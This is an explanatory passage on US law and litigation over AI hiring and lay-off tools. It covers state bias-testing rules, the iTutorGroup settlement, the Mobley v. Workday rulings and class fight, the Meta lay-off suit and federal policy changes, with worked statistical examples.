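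California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions, in force since 1 October 2025, leave bias testing voluntary. If an applicant claims discrimination, however, the quality, date and results of any testing count as evidence, as does the absence of testing. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. The state postponed the law and then replaced it before those requirements took effect with Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. Neither version requires employers to publish impact ratios, as New York City does.

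Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, also signed in May 2026, resembles the Californian approach. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider bias testing but does not have to, so a good audit does not guarantee the employer protection. From 1 October 2027, employers must also disclose a tool's purpose, its trade name, the kinds of data it uses and how it assesses people.

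## Workday and Meta in court

Audit laws depend on what employers choose to publish, whereas a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records. The simplest American case about hiring software, which the EEOC brought against iTutorGroup in 2022, hardly depended on such records. The company hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that the software had turned away more than 200 qualified people. One rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000.

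That applicant had in effect run a correspondence audit with one pair of applications. One pair was enough to expose the rule because a fixed age limit treats everyone over it in the same way. The age limit was also clearly disparate treatment, so nobody had to calculate selection rates. Most hiring software has no such rule and instead produces a score that an employer may follow or ignore. A single rejection shows very little about that kind of software.

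### How a vendor became the defendant

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its recruitment platform, and all of them had rejected him. Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that some rejections came within hours, which suggested to the plaintiffs that no person had read the applications. Mobley's résumé listed Morehouse College, a possible proxy for race.

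An applicant can be rejected a hundred times without discrimination. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's platform in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of an offer, only about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. But an applicant with a 3% chance at each job would get none about 5% of the time.

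Because Workday was not the employer, Mobley first had to show that the law applied to it. In January 2024 the court dismissed his claim because he had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency", according to the law firm Proskauer. He then argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent. On 12 July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that theory as plausible, a decision that Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) calls a landmark. Employers had allegedly delegated to the software the recruiters' traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

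The ruling does not make every software company liable. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet software would not be the employer's agent. Workday might be an agent because its software allegedly made its own recommendations. Lin rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, leaving the claim of disparate impact.

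Workday denies the claims. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and only compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer wants. It also said the tools are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. That would answer a charge of disparate treatment, but comparing skills can still have a disparate impact. An older programmer's résumé, for example, may well list older programming languages.

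### The age collective

On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people have to join individually. She explained her reasons in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The standard at this stage is low. The plaintiffs had to make substantial allegations that one policy had affected them all, and certification meant only that other applicants would be notified of the case.

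The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020, if three things are true:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- Workday passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the résumé and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it recommends nobody, so the collective had no members. Lin replied that a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, but left the parties to work out whether a "good" or "fair" rating could too.

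Workday also objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants vary in their qualifications. Lin decided that the main question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, was the same for all the applicants. Members seeking a court order to stop the practice would not have to show that they deserved the job, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. A claim for money could depend much more on each person's qualifications.

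Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period and warned that the case could have hundreds of millions of plaintiffs. More than 15,000 people had joined the case by November 2026.

The age claim could also fail on legal grounds, regardless of the data. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act's ban on disparate impact protects employees but not applicants. Lin ruled that applicants can sue, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeal after the trial could still end the federal age claim. Even if the claim survives, the Act lets an employer defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

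### The June 2026 ruling

In November 2025 Mobley asked to add three more named plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin issued a mixed ruling on the new complaint in March 2026. The lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up the ruling's effect as "not much, carry on".

The next ruling, on 22 June 2026, was more substantive. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Lin allowed the California claims, even for applicants who lived outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under California law, Workday would be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not the employer was liable.

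Lin also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who alleges that hiring algorithms can detect signs of illness such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) gives gaps in employment history as another example. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. None of these rulings tested whether the allegations were true.

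### Evidence the plaintiffs lack

To measure disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to know whom the software scored, what result each person got and which group each belonged to. Workday hosts this information, but under its contracts the employers own it. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that Workday therefore did not control the applicant data and could not be forced to produce it, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026). The plaintiffs would have to get it from the employers.

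Workday gave the plaintiffs' lawyers a list of its customers in October 2025, but three months later they had not sent a single subpoena to an outside party, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). Judge Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", and questioned whether they could adequately represent so many people. The delay was partly because Workday was still producing documents and the parties had not settled the plan for notifying applicants until December.

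The plaintiffs also asked for Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Beeler refused because the material was privileged, since the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results in giving legal advice. According to a summary on the news site PYMNTS, Workday still had to hand over the historical data underlying its audits. An expert might be able to repeat some of the testing with those data.

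Workday told Sellers's publication that it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". The privilege prevents the plaintiffs from checking the tests behind that statement, though it is legitimate, and companies might test less without it. New York City's law has faults, but it does require some numbers to be public.

### The fight over group treatment

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes for claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, so it learns to favor applicants who resemble them. Workday disputes this. If the plaintiffs are right, the tools have the same weakness as the custom tests that Raghavan and colleagues described in 2019.

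Workday replied on 10 November 2026 with two filings. It opposed the classes in one and asked Lin to break up the age collective in the other. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both. The filings list three disputed features: Candidate Skills Match, which is the rating described above; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants whom a recruiter might consider again. The last two come from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Workday says the features were trained on different data and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

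The tools at issue have changed since the case began, which is understandable because Mobley could not see which software had handled his applications. In 2025 the parties were arguing over Candidate Skills Match and the Workday Assessment Connector. The plaintiffs said the Connector learned employers' preferences, while Workday said it was only a link to other companies' products.

Workday's most basic objection is that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them. An employer may have had the features switched off. The plaintiffs bear the burden of proof on this point, but they do not have the records. Workday had told the court in 2025 that, with a customer's consent, it could look up the rating Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant.

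Workday's second objection is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. If so, the age claim currently has no statistical support. However, this description of the report comes from Workday's motion to defeat the claim. The proposed classes also cover race, sex and disability. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years or work history could stand in for the missing ages, but errors in those estimates would tend to hide a disparity, as with Meta's estimates of race.

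Workday's third objection concerns the plaintiffs' own accounts. They reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This sounds like a natural experiment in which the software made no difference. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected, so their accounts would look alike even if the software did harm. In this invented example, 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people apply to each kind of employer:

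| | Younger applicants advanced | Older applicants advanced | Older rate ÷ younger rate | What rejected older applicants report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature off | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | Rejection or silence |
| Feature on | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | Rejection or silence |

The feature causes 40 more older applicants to be rejected, but the 880 rejected by employers that use it would describe the same experience as the 840 rejected by employers that don't. Only the rates for both age groups reveal the difference, and only if the two kinds of employer are otherwise alike. Records from one employer before and after it switched the feature on would be better evidence. Workday's comparison does show that rejection or silence is not by itself a sign that AI was involved.

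The company also argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. The plaintiffs' theory gives this some support, because a model trained on each employer's staff would be biased differently at each one. Lin answered in 2025 that a single policy can have an overall disparate impact even if its effect varies from place to place. She also said Workday could return with evidence that its system does not work uniformly. She will now apply a stricter standard.

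Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, according to Mills, but few people could afford a statistical study of an employer's software over one lost job.

A lawsuit against another vendor, Eightfold AI, is meant to avoid the need for statistics. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, alleges that the company compiles profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure, Mills reports. The claim is based on consumer-reporting law, which gives people the right to see and correct reports that companies sell about them. If it succeeds, applicants could learn that software had scored them and check the data it used, but they would not learn how it treated other people.

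### Meta's lay-offs

Employees are more likely than applicants to know how a company measures them. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued over their selection for lay-offs affecting about 8,000 people, a tenth of the workforce. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, report that all 26 had taken protected leave and requested or received a disability accommodation. About half had taken leave for pregnancy, a new child or other family care.

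The suit claims that Meta chose people partly with internal AI systems, records of keystrokes and other activity, algorithm-assisted performance rankings, and dashboards of how much each employee used AI tools. Someone on leave types nothing and uses no AI tools. If a score adds up a year's activity, an employee who completes ten tasks a month gets 120 for a full year but 80 for a year with four months of leave, despite working at the same pace. The employees say Meta did not account for their leave or conduct the individual review that the law requires.

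Dividing each total by the months worked would fix this example, but it would not help an employee whose disability slows their work, because their monthly rate is lower too. The question then is whether the employer should have adjusted the job or the measure.

The plaintiffs also claim a disparate impact on women, who take more pregnancy and caregiving leave. The size of the disparity depends on whether one compares the rates at which women and men lose their jobs or keep them. If an employer lays off half of those who took long leave and 8% of everyone else, and 10% of women and 4% of men took such leave, it lays off 12.2% of women and 9.7% of men. Women are then 26% more likely to lose their jobs, but they keep them at 0.97 times the men's rate, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. The effect on people who took leave is far clearer, since only 50% of them keep their jobs, against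 92% of the others. Laws that protect leave and disability address that effect directly, and they also cover the four male plaintiffs who took parental leave.

Meta said the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. As with Workday's similar defence, the company's account and the plaintiffs' could both be partly true. A manager who chooses from a list ranked by software makes the decision, but the ranking may influence it. One plaintiff also alleges that a manager warned him he would be selected if he took medical leave. If he can prove that, his claim does not depend on how any algorithm worked.

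The experience of 26 people who chose to sue cannot show how often Meta selected others who took leave. That would require records for the whole workforce. When an employer asks a group of laid-off staff to waive age claims in return for severance pay, federal law requires it to list the job titles and ages of those it did and did not select, but not who had been on leave. The public may never see the full records, because the lawsuit asked the court only to keep the plaintiffs employed while they took their claims to arbitration, which is usually private.

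### The federal retreat

The federal government once helped with such cases. In 2024 the EEOC opposed Workday's motion to dismiss Mobley's claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the agency cited its own guidance on measuring the adverse impact of AI, and later deleted that guidance.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). The administration argues that the doctrine undermines meritocracy and encourages treating any racial or sexual imbalance in a workforce as discrimination. Ortutay and Olson report that the order led the EEOC to drop cases it had brought on behalf of some workers. A case like iTutorGroup's would be largely unaffected, because an explicit age limit is disparate treatment. The order matters most for tools that score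 applicants without using a protected trait, as Workday says its tools do.

Workers can still sue after the EEOC turns down their complaints, but they lack the agency's investigative powers. The EEOC can open an investigation without a worker's complaint and demand an employer's records before deciding whether to sue. A private plaintiff generally has to survive a motion to dismiss before seeing much evidence, and Mobley needed 17 months to get past that stage.

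Mills reports that since 1 January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. California's law may now apply outside the state, because under the June ruling a vendor based there can be liable for how it screens applicants in other states. So far that is one district judge's reading, made at a stage when she had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.
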